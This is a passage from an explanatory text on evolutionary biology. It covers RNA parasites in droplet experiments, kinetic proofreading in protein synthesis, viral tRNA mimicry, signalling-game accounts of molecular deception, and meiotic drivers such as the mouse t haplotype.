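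The other remedy is to enclose the molecules in small groups. Eörs Szathmáry and László Demeter described how this could work in their stochastic corrector model of 1987. Suppose a protocell starts with two helpful molecules and two parasites. It grows to eight molecules, but the parasites multiply faster, so only three of the eight are helpful. The protocell then divides, and each daughter receives four molecules at random. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose a daughter's four molecules, and 35 of them include at least two helpful ones. Half the daughters therefore have at least as many helpful molecules as their mother started with, and one in 14 has three.

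If protocells with more helpful molecules divide sooner, their extra descendants can offset the parasites' gains within each protocell, as in Shou's example of the two groups of six. This works only if each protocell holds few molecules. With a hundred times as many, nearly every daughter would receive close to the same mixture of three helpful molecules in eight, so there would be little variation for selection to act on.

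Random distribution can also leave some hosts in droplets without parasites. If droplets contain an average of *m* parasites each, scattered independently, the proportion with none is *e*^−*m*, from the Poisson distribution. This is 61% of droplets at an average of 0.5 parasites per droplet and 5% at an average of 3.

### Droplets with and without selection

Matsumura, Kun and colleagues (2016), in *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*, tested whether temporary compartments would be enough. Their starting RNA contained a ribozyme, an RNA that acts as a catalyst. The ribozyme cut a test molecule, which made the droplet glow orange, and this represented a contribution to the group. The experimenters supplied a separate enzyme, Qβ replicase, to copy the RNA.

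The experiment had three versions, each run in duplicate. The first used an undivided solution. The second divided the same volume into about a million droplets, each 28 micrometres across, and pooled their contents after three hours of copying. The third also used droplets, but a machine kept only those that glowed brightly enough before pooling. Each round started with a small sample of RNA from the one before.

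In the undivided solution, shorter and faster-growing parasites had eliminated the ribozyme by round 4. In the unsorted droplets, the ribozyme had essentially disappeared by round 7. With sorting, more than 86% of the droplets in which RNA had multiplied still contained working ribozymes at round 9. Sorting also rescued a population that began with four parasites for every ribozyme. Although these parasites grew 1.46 times as fast as the ribozyme, the ribozyme's share rose from 19% to 92% within three rounds.

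The parasites never vanished. The ribozyme's share in the final round was 83% when droplets started with an average of 0.6 RNA molecules, but only 28% when they started with 6.9, because most ribozymes then shared a droplet with parasites. Blokhuis, Lacoste and colleagues (2018) likewise identified compartment size and the parasites' growth advantage as the key quantities in their theoretical study, *Selection dynamics in transient compartmentalization*. Sorting also changed which parasites did well. In the simulations by Matsumura and colleagues, parasites that grew 1.60 times as fast as the ribozyme won without sorting, while the most common parasites under sorting grew only 1.18 times as fast. A very fast parasite left too little ribozyme in its droplet for the droplet to pass sorting.

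The sorting machine responded to a cue, so this is not a pure case of structural suppression. But it assessed whole droplets and never identified individual parasites, so a mild parasite survived if it shared a droplet with enough ribozyme. Matsumura and colleagues argue that sorting in nature would not require a machine if droplets with more functional molecules contributed more RNA to the next round. This did not happen in their unsorted droplets because every droplet contained replicase, including those with only parasites.

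### Hosts that make their own enzyme

Norikazu Ichihashi and his collaborators built a system that does have this effect. In *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system* (2016), Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues used a host RNA of about 2,000 nucleotides that encodes the main part of Qβ replicase. They supplied protein-making machinery from the bacterium *E. coli*, but the host had to provide the replicase gene. Parasites of about 220 nucleotides arose on their own when copying errors deleted that gene.

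Every five hours the experimenters moved a fifth of the mixture into fresh ingredients. They compared an undivided solution with droplets about 2 micrometres across, which they stirred hard at each transfer to mix the contents. Parasites appeared within 10 hours in both setups and came to outnumber hosts by about 100 to one. In the undivided solution, hosts and parasites then declined until they were undetectable, and neither reappeared in five further rounds. In the droplets, hosts and parasites also declined, but they began to increase again after 45 hours, peaked at around 70 hours and then declined again.

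The decline made the recovery possible because repeated dilution left fewer parasites per droplet, so more hosts were in droplets without any. At an average of 0.25 parasites per droplet, a host has a 78% chance of being in a parasite-free one. There it can multiply undisturbed, and the droplet keeps the host's replicase close by, whereas in an open solution the enzyme would be too dilute to work well. Parasites in a droplet without hosts can't multiply, because they make no replicase. Once hosts become common, parasites share droplets with them again and the cycle repeats.

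This is better evidence against the strong claim than the yeast community grown on a laboratory surface. The parasites arose spontaneously and destroyed the hosts when nothing kept the two apart. The original replicase copied the parasites about five times as efficiently as it copied the hosts, so it did not discriminate against them. A simulation with fixed copying rates produced the same oscillations, so hosts could recover without evolving resistance.

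Hosts still evolved a way to detect parasites. After 43 rounds, Bansho and colleagues purified the replicase of an evolved host and gave it equal amounts of host and parasite RNA. It copied the host, but they could not detect any copies of the parasite. The enzyme's efficiency at copying the parasite had fallen about 2,100-fold. Its efficiency at copying its own host had also fallen, by about 7-fold according to the paper's rate constants (the paper prints 74-fold, which does not match them).

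Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, extended the same run to 120 rounds. Two new classes of parasite appeared, which they named β and γ; the original short class was α. They then took common hosts and parasites from different rounds and let them compete in pairs for three hours.

| Host from | Parasite | Growth of the parasite |
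|---|---|---|
| The start | α, round 13 | About 200-fold |
| Round 99 | α, round 13 | Negligible |
| Round 99 | β, round 99 | About 20-fold |
| Round 115 | β, round 99 | Less than 2-fold |
| Round 115 | γ, round 115 | About 20-fold |

Each new host resisted an earlier parasite, and a new parasite then evolved that could exploit that host. The β parasite (about 1,000 nucleotides) and the γ parasite (about 500) were longer than α, and both retained part of a site that the replicase recognises. Furubayashi and colleagues suggest that the replicase had come to rely more on this site, so parasites without it, such as α, could no longer use the enzyme. If so, being shorter helped a parasite only as long as it kept the sequence it needed to be copied. This explanation is plausible but rests on a single run of the experiment.

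### From an arms race to a network

Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, continued the run to 240 rounds (1,200 hours) of copying. Until about round 190, three host lineages fluctuated widely, sometimes becoming undetectable and sometimes making up nearly all the hosts. After that, all three persisted alongside two parasite lineages. One host's replicase copied all five lineages. One parasite depended on that host, while the other could use the replicase of any of the three.

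The parasites helped keep the hosts diverse. In simulations, removing the specialised parasite allowed its host to displace another host lineage. Removing the specialised parasite's host eliminated the parasite, and an experiment confirmed this second result. The known interactions do not fully explain what happened when the experimenters started again with one representative of each lineage. One host soon disappeared, while the other four lineages persisted for at least 22 rounds.

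Two further runs also produced several coexisting lineages, through different mutations. Both started from the first run's population at about round 75, so they do not show whether the early steps would happen again.

Mizuuchi and colleagues describe the host whose replicase copies every lineage as cooperative. Under the definition used by West and colleagues, it is cooperative only if this broad copying evolved at least partly because it benefited the other lineages. The experiment shows that the other lineages benefit, but not that this benefit helped broad copying evolve. The replicase might copy every lineage simply because it discriminates poorly. The distinction between host and parasite is also not sharp. In an earlier experiment, about 60% of the host RNA population did not produce a working replicase, although these molecules were not the shortened kind that the researchers counted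 as parasites.

How often the droplets mix can decide the outcome. *Sustainability of a Compartmentalized Host-Parasite Replicator System under Periodic Washout-Mixing Cycles* argues that compartments only delay a takeover unless something also removes the parasites, as periodic washing out and mixing can. But too much mixing puts the population at risk again. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) reports an experiment in which Ichihashi's group moved RNA from the long-run experiment into a reactor that stirred it gently but continuously, which mixed the droplets' contents more often. The population lost its diversity and often went extinct. The researchers think that low numbers of hosts let harmful mutations accumulate by chance, which reduced the numbers further.

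Mixing can also be incomplete. *Compositional memory matters for early molecular systems* (2026) models compartments that can keep part of their contents from one round to the next, a middle case between lasting protocells and droplets that lose their identity at every transfer.

### Whether parasites are inevitable

In *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017) use thought experiments to argue more generally that parasites must arise among simple replicators and persist as life evolves, because states without parasites are evolutionarily unstable.

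The argument that parasites must arise depends on how easily a genome can lose the ability to make replicase, the enzyme that copies it. Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues (2018), in *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts*, model the simplest case, in which one mutation stops a genome from producing replicase but leaves it able to use replicase made by other genomes. Such a mutation is always possible when the gene for the enzyme and the site the enzyme recognises are separate stretches of sequence, and with enough copying it will eventually occur.

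The argument that parasites must persist depends on defences slowing their hosts' multiplication. If the defences keep every parasite out, hosts get no current benefit from maintaining them. Mutants without the defences multiply slightly faster and spread, which leaves the population open to the next parasite. The same reasoning applies to the genomes of living cells, where transposons and plasmids copy themselves to the detriment of their carriers.

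Parasites have also arisen among computer programs. In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a virtual computer in which short programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. He started it with a program of 80 instructions. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that had no copying routine and ran a neighbouring program's. Resistant hosts evolved, followed by programs that used parasites' processor time to copy themselves. Ray had allowed programs to read and run one another's code, which made each copying routine a public good. Avida is a later system of this kind. Luis Zaman and colleagues deliberately introduced parasites into it and reported in 2014 that hosts evolving alongside them developed more complex abilities than hosts evolving without them.

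These cases support the claim that parasites arise readily, but how soon depends on which enzyme copies the RNA. *In vitro characterisation of the MS2 RNA polymerase complex* reports that Qβ replicase began producing small, fast-multiplying RNAs within about 10 minutes, even without a template. The replicase of MS2, a related virus, produced none in 75 minutes. Spiegelman's experiment and the droplet experiments all used Qβ replicase, so parasites may generally appear more slowly than those experiments suggest.

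A population can contain parasites every time it is sampled even if each parasite lineage soon dies out, because new mutations can produce more. The long droplet experiment found evidence of both lasting lineages and new ones. The α parasites carried 18 mutations that the hosts lacked, which indicates that they had evolved separately for a long time. But one parasite found at round 94 matched a host from that round except for the deleted section, so it had probably just arisen from that host.

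Strong enough selection among compartments can eliminate a lineage of parasites. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* simulates protocells in which a quarter of the molecules are parasites at the start. Even when these multiplied 50% faster than the useful genes, their share began to fall in the second generation, and they had practically disappeared after about 16. The simulation introduced parasites only at the start, so it does not rule out new ones arising by mutation. But it does show why the argument about the burden of defence may not apply to structural suppression. A mutant can gain by dropping a defence that has no other use, but a protocell that lost its membrane would also lose the genes it needs to grow.

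## Error checking and forgery in protein synthesis

The host RNAs in the droplet experiments could make their own replicase only because the experimenters supplied the machinery for protein synthesis. Living cells build this machinery themselves. It rarely makes mistakes, but it translates any RNA with the right features, including viral RNA.

Messenger RNA (mRNA), a working copy of a gene, specifies a protein as a series of three-nucleotide codons. Transfer RNA (tRNA) is an L-shaped adaptor. Three nucleotides at one end, the anticodon, pair with a codon, and the other end carries an amino acid. Loading enzymes (aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases) attach the amino acids to tRNAs. During translation, the ribosome moves along the mRNA, admits a loaded tRNA for each codon and adds its amino acid to a growing chain until it reaches a stop codon.

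The ribosome checks whether codon and anticodon match, but it barely checks the amino acid attached to the tRNA. François Chapeville and colleagues showed this in 1962 by attaching cysteine to its tRNA and then chemically converting the cysteine to alanine. The ribosome put alanine where the message specified cysteine. So if an enzyme loads the wrong amino acid onto a tRNA, the error passes into the protein unless the enzyme corrects it first.

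| Stage | An accidental error | A forgery | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | The enzyme attaches valine to isoleucine's tRNA | A viral RNA folds like a tRNA and receives an amino acid | The enzyme removes wrong amino acids |
| Matching on the ribosome | A tRNA with a similar anticodon gets in | A viral RNA takes the place of a tRNA | Wrong tRNAs usually fall off before the chain grows |
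| The message | A stop codon comes too early or is missing | A viral mRNA has the chemical cap of a host mRNA | The cell destroys faulty messages and some foreign ones |

### Kinetic proofreading

Suppose a right and a wrong molecule compete for the same binding site and are equally common. Let ΔΔ*G* be the difference in their binding energies, *T* the temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant, so that *kT* measures the energy of random thermal motion. At equilibrium, the ratio of wrong to right molecules in the site is

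*f*₀ = exp(−ΔΔ*G*/*kT*).

A binding energy difference of 4.6 *kT* gives an error rate of 1 in 100, but the difference between a matching tRNA and a near-match is smaller than this. According to *Many will enter, few will win* (2025), the two differ by only one or two hydrogen bonds, and several near-matches compete for each codon, so binding alone would give an error rate above 5%. At 5%, a chain of 300 amino acids would be free of errors about once in five million attempts. For even half of such chains to be free of errors, the error rate has to be below about 0.2%.

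John Hopfield in 1974 and Jacques Ninio in 1975 independently proposed a way past this limit. Hopfield called it kinetic proofreading, and it uses the same small difference in binding more than once.

Suppose that both molecules bind equally fast, but that the right one falls off at a rate of 1 per second and the wrong one at 100 per second. A bound molecule can also go on to the next stage, at a rate of *v* per second whichever kind it is. The chance that it goes on before falling off is *v*/(1 + *v*) for a right molecule and *v*/(100 + *v*) for a wrong one. The ratio of wrong to right molecules that go on is therefore

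(1 + *v*)/(100 + *v*).

When *v* is very small, this is close to 1/100, the equilibrium error *f*₀. When *v* is 100, it is about 1/2, because nearly all the right molecules and half the wrong ones go on before they can fall off.

Now add a second stage, in which the molecule is still bound and can again fall off. If the first stage is slow, one wrong molecule enters the second for every 100 right ones. Wrong molecules again fall off 100 times as fast, so if the second stage is slow too, the error among finished products approaches

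*f*₀ × *f*₀ = *f*₀²,

or 1 in 10,000.

This works only if molecules reach the second stage through the first and practically never go back. If they could move freely in both directions, or bind directly in the second stage, the system would settle at equilibrium. The error would then be *f*₀ however many stages there were, because only the difference in binding energy would matter. The cell prevents this by coupling the step between the stages to a reaction that releases a lot of energy, such as splitting GTP, which makes the step effectively irreversible.

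The energy and time needed rise steeply as the error nears its lower limit. If *v* is 1 at the second stage, half the right molecules that reach it fall off, and the overall error is about 1 in 5,000. If *v* is 0.01, the error roughly halves, to about 1 in 9,900, but 100 of every 101 right molecules fall off. Each has already used a GTP, so the energy needed for one correct product rises from 2 GTPs to 101, and the time spent at the second stage rises from 1 second to 100.

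*Many will enter, few will win* reports that ribosomes' measured reaction rates give nearly the highest possible speed, but an error rate about ten times higher than it could be. This trade-off between speed and accuracy is not equally strict in every network. *The energy cost and optimal design of networks for biological discrimination* (2021) finds that error and energy use constrain each other, while changes in the stability of the intermediate states can alter speed separately. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* argues that speed, accuracy and energy use conflict only when a system operates at the edge of its capacity.

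Further stages could reduce the error to *f*₀³ or lower. Some immune cells appear to use the same principle to tell foreign molecules from the body's own.

### Accuracy in practice

Isoleucine and valine differ by a single CH₂ group, which makes them hard for the loading enzyme to tell apart. Before attaching an amino acid, the enzyme activates it using ATP, another energy carrier. When the two amino acids are equally common, the isoleucine enzyme activates valine about once for every 150 to 200 isoleucines. But when Loftfield and Vanderjagt examined rabbit haemoglobin in 1972, they found valine in isoleucine's place at only about 2 to 6 positions in 10,000, so something was removing most of the mistakes after activation.

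In 1976, Hopfield and colleagues found that the enzyme used about 270 ATP molecules for each valine that ended up on isoleucine's tRNA, and about 1.5 for each isoleucine. Nearly all the activated valine was therefore wasted, as proofreading predicts, along with about a third of the activated isoleucine.

The enzyme also applies a second, different test. Its first pocket excludes amino acids that are too large. Its second pocket is too small for isoleucine but admits smaller amino acids such as valine, which a reaction with water then detaches. *Kinetic Proofreading at Single Molecular Level* notes that Hopfield's original scheme has proved inadequate for several such processes, and that different enzymes edit in different ways.

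Selection on the ribosome is closer to the scheme. A protein called an elongation factor brings each loaded tRNA to the ribosome with a GTP attached. Many near-matches fall off immediately. A good match speeds up the splitting of the GTP. The elongation factor then lets go, and the tRNA either moves fully into place or falls off. Near-matches are more likely to fall off at this second point too. *Kinetic Proofreading Can Enhance Specificity in a Nonenzymatic DNA Strand Displacement Network* gives the error rate of translation as about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 97% of chains of 300 amino acids would have no errors. Other estimates are as high as 1 in 1,000, which would leave 74% without errors.

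Accuracy also depends on chemical details outside the pairing of codon and anticodon. Christine Dunham's group at Emory University (2026) reported that removing a single methyl group makes the ribosome less accurate. The group studies errors such as frameshifting, in which the ribosome slips along the message and misreads every codon after that point.

### Faulty messages and stalled ribosomes

A ribosome can read every codon correctly and still make a useless protein if the messenger RNA is faulty. A nonsense mutation puts a stop codon in the middle of a gene, which cuts the protein short. *The Origins and Recent Promise of Nonsense Suppressor tRNAs* (The Scientist) attributes 10 to 15% of genetic diseases to these mutations.

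Animals, plants and fungi destroy many of these messages through nonsense-mediated decay. In mammals, the cue comes from splicing, in which the cell cuts noncoding stretches out of a new mRNA and joins the rest. Splicing leaves a cluster of proteins just upstream of each join, and the first ribosome to travel along the message knocks these clusters off as it passes. The normal stop codon usually lies after the last join, so no cluster remains. If the ribosome stops more than about 50 nucleotides before the last join, a cluster remains further along, and proteins that respond to the combination of a stopped ribosome and a remaining cluster trigger the mRNA's destruction.

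The cue causes both misses and false alarms. An early stop codon after the last join has no cluster after it, so the cell misses it. Some healthy messages have a join after their normal stop codon, and the cell destroys many of these too. In some genes, though, this destruction now regulates how much protein the cell makes.

The opposite fault is a message that breaks off before any stop codon. The ribosome reaches the end and stalls with an unfinished protein attached. Bacteria free it by trans-translation, using an RNA called tmRNA. Part of tmRNA folds like a tRNA and carries alanine, and another part works as a short mRNA. tmRNA enters the empty site where the next tRNA should go, and the ribosome adds the alanine to the protein. The ribosome then switches from the broken message to the one in tmRNA, which encodes a short tag and ends with a stop codon. The ribosome comes free, and enzymes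 that respond to the tag destroy the protein. Other enzymes destroy the broken mRNA.

### Why an error is not a cheat

These checks are some of the most accurate forms of discrimination in biology, but most of the errors they remove are not cheating. A tRNA that carries the wrong amino acid doesn't produce more tRNAs of its kind. The genes for the tRNA, the loading enzyme and the faulty protein are all in one genome, and all of them are passed on less if the cell does badly. Such mistakes recur because molecules move at random, and no lineage benefits from them. The accuracy of translation is therefore not evidence for the strong claim that cooperation lasts only where something detects and removes cheats.

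A viral RNA that passes as a host molecule leaves more copies of itself. *How Mitochondrial Signaling Games May Shape and Stabilize the Nuclear-Mitochondrial Symbiosis* defines a molecular signal as deceptive if the gene that sends it gains fitness at the expense of the gene that responds. The virus also meets the conditions for cheating proposed by Ghoul and colleagues, because it gains by diverting a service that evolved for the host's own messages. Ariza-Mateos and Gómez (2017), in *Viral tRNA Mimicry from a Biocommunicative Perspective*, discuss mimicry as the product of selection for false recognition.

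Valine will always be one CH₂ group smaller than isoleucine, so an enzyme can use that difference indefinitely. But a viral RNA can evolve to bind more like the host molecule, which shrinks ΔΔ*G*. If ΔΔ*G* reaches zero, *f*₀ is 1, and so is *f*₀² or any higher power. Repeating a test reduces random mistakes, but it can't detect a forgery that has the property the test measures, so the host then needs a different cue.

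### The counterfeit end of a plant virus

Turnip yellow mosaic virus infects turnips, cabbages and related plants. Its genome is one strand of RNA, about 6,300 nucleotides long, that also serves as an mRNA. In 1970 a group that included Chapeville found that a loading enzyme attaches valine to this RNA, a discovery Ariza-Mateos and Gómez call fortuitous. The host's valine tRNA took no part in the reaction, so the valine had to be on the end of the viral genome.

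That end carries a valine anticodon. *Exploiting tRNAs to Boost Virulence* reports that in wheat extracts the enzyme loads this end about as fast as the real valine tRNA.

The virus achieves this with a different structure. In an ordinary tRNA, the two ends of the strand pair with each other to form the arm that carries the amino acid. The viral version has only one free end, because the other continues into the rest of the genome. The free end instead folds back on itself in a shape called a pseudoknot. *An RNA tertiary switch by modifying how helices are tethered* (Ganser, Mustoe and Al-Hashimi, 2014) explains how a single base pair holds the whole structure in an L. Without the four nucleotides that include one half of this pair, the structure loses its L-shape and loading falls by 25%.

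Passing as a tRNA affects when the virus makes proteins and when it copies itself. The host's elongation factor binds to the loaded end and increases translation. It also seems to block the viral copying enzyme, which starts from the same end. The researchers who solved the structure proposed that once the virus has made enough of its copying enzyme, the enzyme binds there and breaks up the L-shape, switching the RNA from translation to copying.

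Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DMS‐MaPseq and DREEM Analyses Implicate the Critical Role of RNA Structural Dynamics*, examined the RNA inside infected plants. They found the pseudoknot in about 56% of the viral ends and a different fold, a simple stem and loop, in the other 44%. They made three mutants, one without the pseudoknot, one without the alternative fold and one without either. None could infect plants. Adding 10% of normal viral RNA, to supply any missing viral proteins, produced only about as many infections as that small dose did alone.

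This doesn't show that the virus needs to pass as a tRNA, because all three mutations also reduced copying in the test tube. In a second experiment, which separates the two functions better, Zhu and colleagues attached the viral end to the gene for a fluorescent protein and put it into plant cells. The cells made less of the protein when the pseudoknot was missing, but losing only the alternative fold had no clear effect. The tRNA-like fold therefore helps translation in cells where the virus isn't copying itself. How it helps is less certain. *Host-like RNA Elements Regulate Virus Translation* calls it contentious whether the valine becomes the first amino acid of a viral protein.

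A plant could in principle evolve a valine enzyme with a stricter test, but the enzyme must still load the plant's own valine tRNAs. The more closely a forgery resembles those tRNAs, the more likely a stricter test is to reject the real ones too.

### Sensors of foreign RNA

Plants detect the virus by its double-stranded RNA, not by its resemblance to tRNA. To copy its single-stranded genome, the virus has to make the complementary strand, and the two can pair to form long double-stranded RNA. Plant enzymes called Dicer-like proteins cut this RNA into short pieces, which guide other proteins to silence matching viral RNA. The virus also makes a protein called P69 that suppresses the silencing. Zhu and colleagues point out that the pseudoknot promotes the production of viral proteins, including P69, so the tRNA-like end may also help to suppress silencing.

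Mammalian cells also respond to double-stranded RNA and to how an RNA strand begins. Host mRNAs start with a modified nucleotide called the cap, and methyl groups next to it mark the RNA as the cell's own. Sensors react to RNA that lacks these features. The COVID-19 virus, SARS-CoV-2, gives its own RNA the same features with the help of a protein called nsp16.

These sensors can make serious mistakes. Some of a cell's own RNA folds into double strands, and an enzyme called ADAR1 normally alters it so that it doesn't trigger the sensors. In people who inherit certain faulty versions of ADAR1, a sensor called MDA5 responds to their own RNA, which causes the inflammatory disease Aicardi–Goutières syndrome.

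A cell can also stop most translation when it detects an infection. This keeps the virus from using the ribosomes without the cell having to identify each viral message, but it also stops the cell from making most of its own proteins. Some viruses can evade this defense. Pisareva, Pisarev and Fernández (2018), in *Dual tRNA mimicry in the Cricket Paralysis Virus IRES*, determined the structure of an RNA element that imitates both tRNA and mRNA inside the ribosome. Such elements start translation without a cap, and *Roles of RNA Structures in the Genome Translation* reports that they keep viral protein synthesis going while cap-dependent translation is shut down.

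### Translation as a signalling game

*Origin of biomolecular games* (Massey and Mishra, 2018) treats this subject as a branch of game theory. In a signalling game, a sender has information that a receiver lacks, and the receiver has to act on the signal alone. Here the sender is a gene, the signal is the shape and chemistry of the RNA or protein it encodes, and the receiver is a molecule that binds that RNA or protein. The ribosome, for example, has no access to the gene that a tRNA came from. When sender and receiver both gain from the response, they can settle into a signalling convention, in which a particular signal reliably produces a particular action.

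On this account, translation is a convention that many genes share. Host tRNAs have a common shape that fits the ribosome, and host mRNAs have a common cap and tail. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* (Casey, Massey and Mishra, 2020) calls viral molecules that exploit these features "deceiver" tRNAs and "deceiver" mRNAs, and compares them to harmless insects that look like wasps.

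In this view, most signals within a cell are honest because the genes involved replicate together and so share an interest. Casey and colleagues trace this common interest to the enclosure of early genes in cells, which made the fates of sender and receiver depend on each other. Enclosure is a form of structural suppression, as in the protocells of the previous section. Long association might also turn a parasite into a partner. Arizona State University's *Did the ribosome begin as a parasite?* (2026) describes a 2026 proposal by Michael Lynch and Andrew Ellington that the ribosome began as a virus-like parasite. Lynch says the proposal is by no means a definitive answer.

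Some of the cell's responses resemble sanctions, the penalties that some organisms impose on partners that contribute too little. For example, RNA silencing destroys viral RNA, so the virus reproduces less. Proofreading imposes no penalty, because a rejected tRNA stays intact and can bind again elsewhere.

It's less clear that the game theory explains anything that biochemistry and ordinary natural selection don't. Massey and Mishra propose that molecular deception is diagnostic of selfish behaviour, but resemblance alone isn't enough to identify deception. For example, tmRNA imitates a tRNA to the cell's benefit, and Casey and colleagues list several other helpful imitations. To call an imitation deceptive, a biologist must already know that it benefits one gene at another's expense, which is the conflict that the deception was supposed to reveal.

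The argument about costly signals has a similar weakness. Janwa, Massey and colleagues (2019), in *On the Origin of Biomolecular Networks*, suggest that a molecule's complex shape makes it hard to imitate and therefore trustworthy. But the turnip virus reproduced the shape of a tRNA from a differently connected strand. Evolving the forgery may have taken a long time, but each new copy of the virus needs only a few dozen nucleotides to reproduce it.

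Simulations by Casey and colleagues predict a cycle in which receivers and honest senders settle on a signal, deceivers copy it, and receivers stop responding once deceivers are common enough. However, the simulated receivers were predators deciding which prey to avoid. A predator can stop trusting a colour pattern, but a cell cannot stop responding to its own tRNAs. Casey and colleagues note a similar constraint in the coronavirus spike protein, which has a site that host enzymes cut. The site resembles those in many host proteins, so the host cannot easily change the signal.

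In *What can information-asymmetric games tell us*, Jee, Sundstrom and colleagues used a computational model to show that a signalling convention can be stable even when a different one would transmit information better, and they related this to the genetic code. If the code is partly a convention, changing it should protect a cell from any virus that still uses the old one. Biologists have tried this in *E. coli*. They removed three of the 64 codons from its genome, along with the machinery to read them, but some viruses could still infect the cells because they brought their own tRNAs. The biologists then reassigned two of serine's six codons to leucine. The cells now put leucine into viral proteins wherever the virus used those codons for serine, and they resisted infection.

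One could predict that result from biochemistry alone, but viewing the genetic code as a convention explains why engineers had to produce it. Reassigning a codon changes every protein whose gene contains it, so a cell that changed the code by mutation would damage its own proteins long before it gained any protection from viruses.

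## Selfish genes, plasmids and organelles

The viruses in the previous section exploit machinery that another genome encodes. A gene can also exploit the genome it belongs to. Most animals and plants carry two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that leads to eggs and sperm (gametes), puts one chromosome of each pair into each gamete. If an individual carries two different versions (alleles) of a gene, each allele normally ends up in half of the gametes.

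*The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways for a gene to do better than this. Transposons insert extra copies elsewhere in the genome. Meiotic drivers get into more than half of the working gametes by disabling or outcompeting gametes that lack them.

### Poison and antidote

In fission yeast, some drivers of the *wtf* family produce both a poison and its antidote from a single gene. A cell with one copy of the gene forms four spores, two of which inherit it. The poison reaches all four, but only the two with the gene have the antidote, so the other two die. The driver is then in every surviving spore instead of half of them, but only half as many spores survive.

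The best-studied driver in mammals is the *t* haplotype of the house mouse, a variant of about a third of chromosome 17 that mice inherit as a block. A male with one *t* and one normal chromosome produces equal numbers of sperm carrying each, but *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* reports that up to 99% of his offspring inherit *t*.

Developing sperm remain connected by bridges of cytoplasm. The *t* haplotype carries several "distorter" genes, whose products spread through these bridges to all the sperm and disrupt SMOK, an enzyme that controls swimming. It also carries a "responder" gene for an altered form of SMOK that counteracts the disruption. According to *RAC1 controls progressive movement and competitiveness of mammalian spermatozoa*, the altered enzyme stays in the sperm that carry *t*. The other sperm beat their tails vigorously but make little progress. *The Nucleoside Diphosphate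 Kinase Gene Nme3 Acts as Quantitative Trait Locus* reports that *t* sperm swim no better than an ordinary male's sperm, so their whole advantage comes from harming their rivals.

### How a harmful allele spreads

Suppose that a driver reaches 90% of the gametes of an individual with one copy, and that carriers have a fraction *c* fewer offspring. While the driver is rare, nearly every carrier has just one copy. The driver gets into 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as many gametes as an ordinary allele would, so its numbers change each generation by a factor of

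1.8(1 − *c*).

It spreads if this is greater than 1, which means that *c* can be as high as 44%.

The full calculation also includes individuals with two copies. Let *p* be the driver's share of all copies of the gene, and let (1 + *t*)/2 be the proportion of gametes it reaches, so that *t* = 0.8 here. Its share in the next generation is

*p*′ = (1 − *c*)[*p*² + (1 + *t*)*p*(1 − *p*)] / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is the population's average fitness. If *c* = 0.2 and the driver starts at one copy in a thousand, it makes up 11% of copies after 13 generations, 60% after 18 and 99% after 22. It then has almost no rivals left to displace, so it gains nothing more, but the population still produces a fifth fewer offspring than before.

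The *t* haplotype can't spread this far, because most mice with two copies die before birth or are sterile. If males transmit it to 90% of their offspring, females transmit it to half, and all mice with two copies die, two-thirds of adults should carry it at equilibrium. The actual figure is about 10% of wild house mice, according to *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2 act oppositely*.

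One possible reason is that females often mate with several males. Half of a *t* carrier's sperm swim badly, so he is likely to lose when his sperm compete with another male's. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* examines this explanation in a wild population where the haplotype declined. Sperm competition would limit the spread of *t* without the female or anything else detecting it.

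### Fair meiosis and recombination

Fair meiosis is a form of structural suppression. It puts each of a parent's two copies of a gene into half of the gametes, so an allele can normally become more common only by helping its carrier, or its carrier's relatives, to reproduce.

Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes during meiosis, makes this rule harder to break. If the poison and the antidote come from separate genes, an exchange between them can produce a chromosome that has the poison but no antidote and so destroys the gametes that carry it. The same exchange produces a chromosome with only the antidote, which resists the driver without harming other gametes.

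These exchanges are blocked in many long-lasting drivers. The parts of the *t* haplotype stay together because several stretches of the chromosome are inverted, which prevents normal exchange with the standard version. Drivers in maize, fruit flies and the fungus *Neurospora* have inversions too. But natural selection is less effective at removing harmful mutations from a block that doesn't recombine, so they accumulate. They include the ones that kill mice with two *t* chromosomes. Such mutations can limit the driver's spread.

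Neither safeguard is complete. Recombination cannot easily separate a *wtf* poison from its antidote when one gene encodes both, and this family of drivers has existed for more than 100 million years. X and Y chromosomes barely recombine with each other, which allows drivers that need several genes. Biologists have found more than 20 drivers on the sex chromosomes of *Drosophila* fruit flies, and only one elsewhere in their genomes. This is partly because drivers on sex chromosomes are easier to notice, since they skew the ratio of sons to daughters.

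### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament. A selfish gene that harms its carrier also harms nearly all the other genes in the genome, so selection favours mutations in those genes if they suppress the selfish one. Because there are so many of these genes, a suppressor is likely to arise in at least one of them.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled this argument for selfish genes that benefit by changing a trait of the organism, such as the sex ratio of its offspring. A stronger distortion of the trait gives the gene a larger transmission advantage but costs the organism more. Once the gene has spread to everyone, an individual without a suppressor has fitness 1 − *c*_trait, where *c*_trait is the cost of the distortion. An individual with a suppressor has fitness 1 − *c*_sup, where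 *c*_sup is the cost of suppression. The suppressor therefore spreads when

*c*_sup < *c*_trait.

In one of their examples, a distortion of strength *k* gives a transmission advantage of *k* and reduces the organism's fitness by *k*/2, while suppression reduces it by 0.1. A gene with *k* = 0.1 reaches 55% of gametes and reduces fitness by 5%. Suppressing it would reduce fitness more than tolerating it, so it persists. But selection favors mutants that distort the trait more strongly, and these replace it. Once *k* exceeds 0.2, a suppressor can spread. The selfish gene then no longer gains in transmission, while its carriers still lose fitness from suppressing it, so it disappears.

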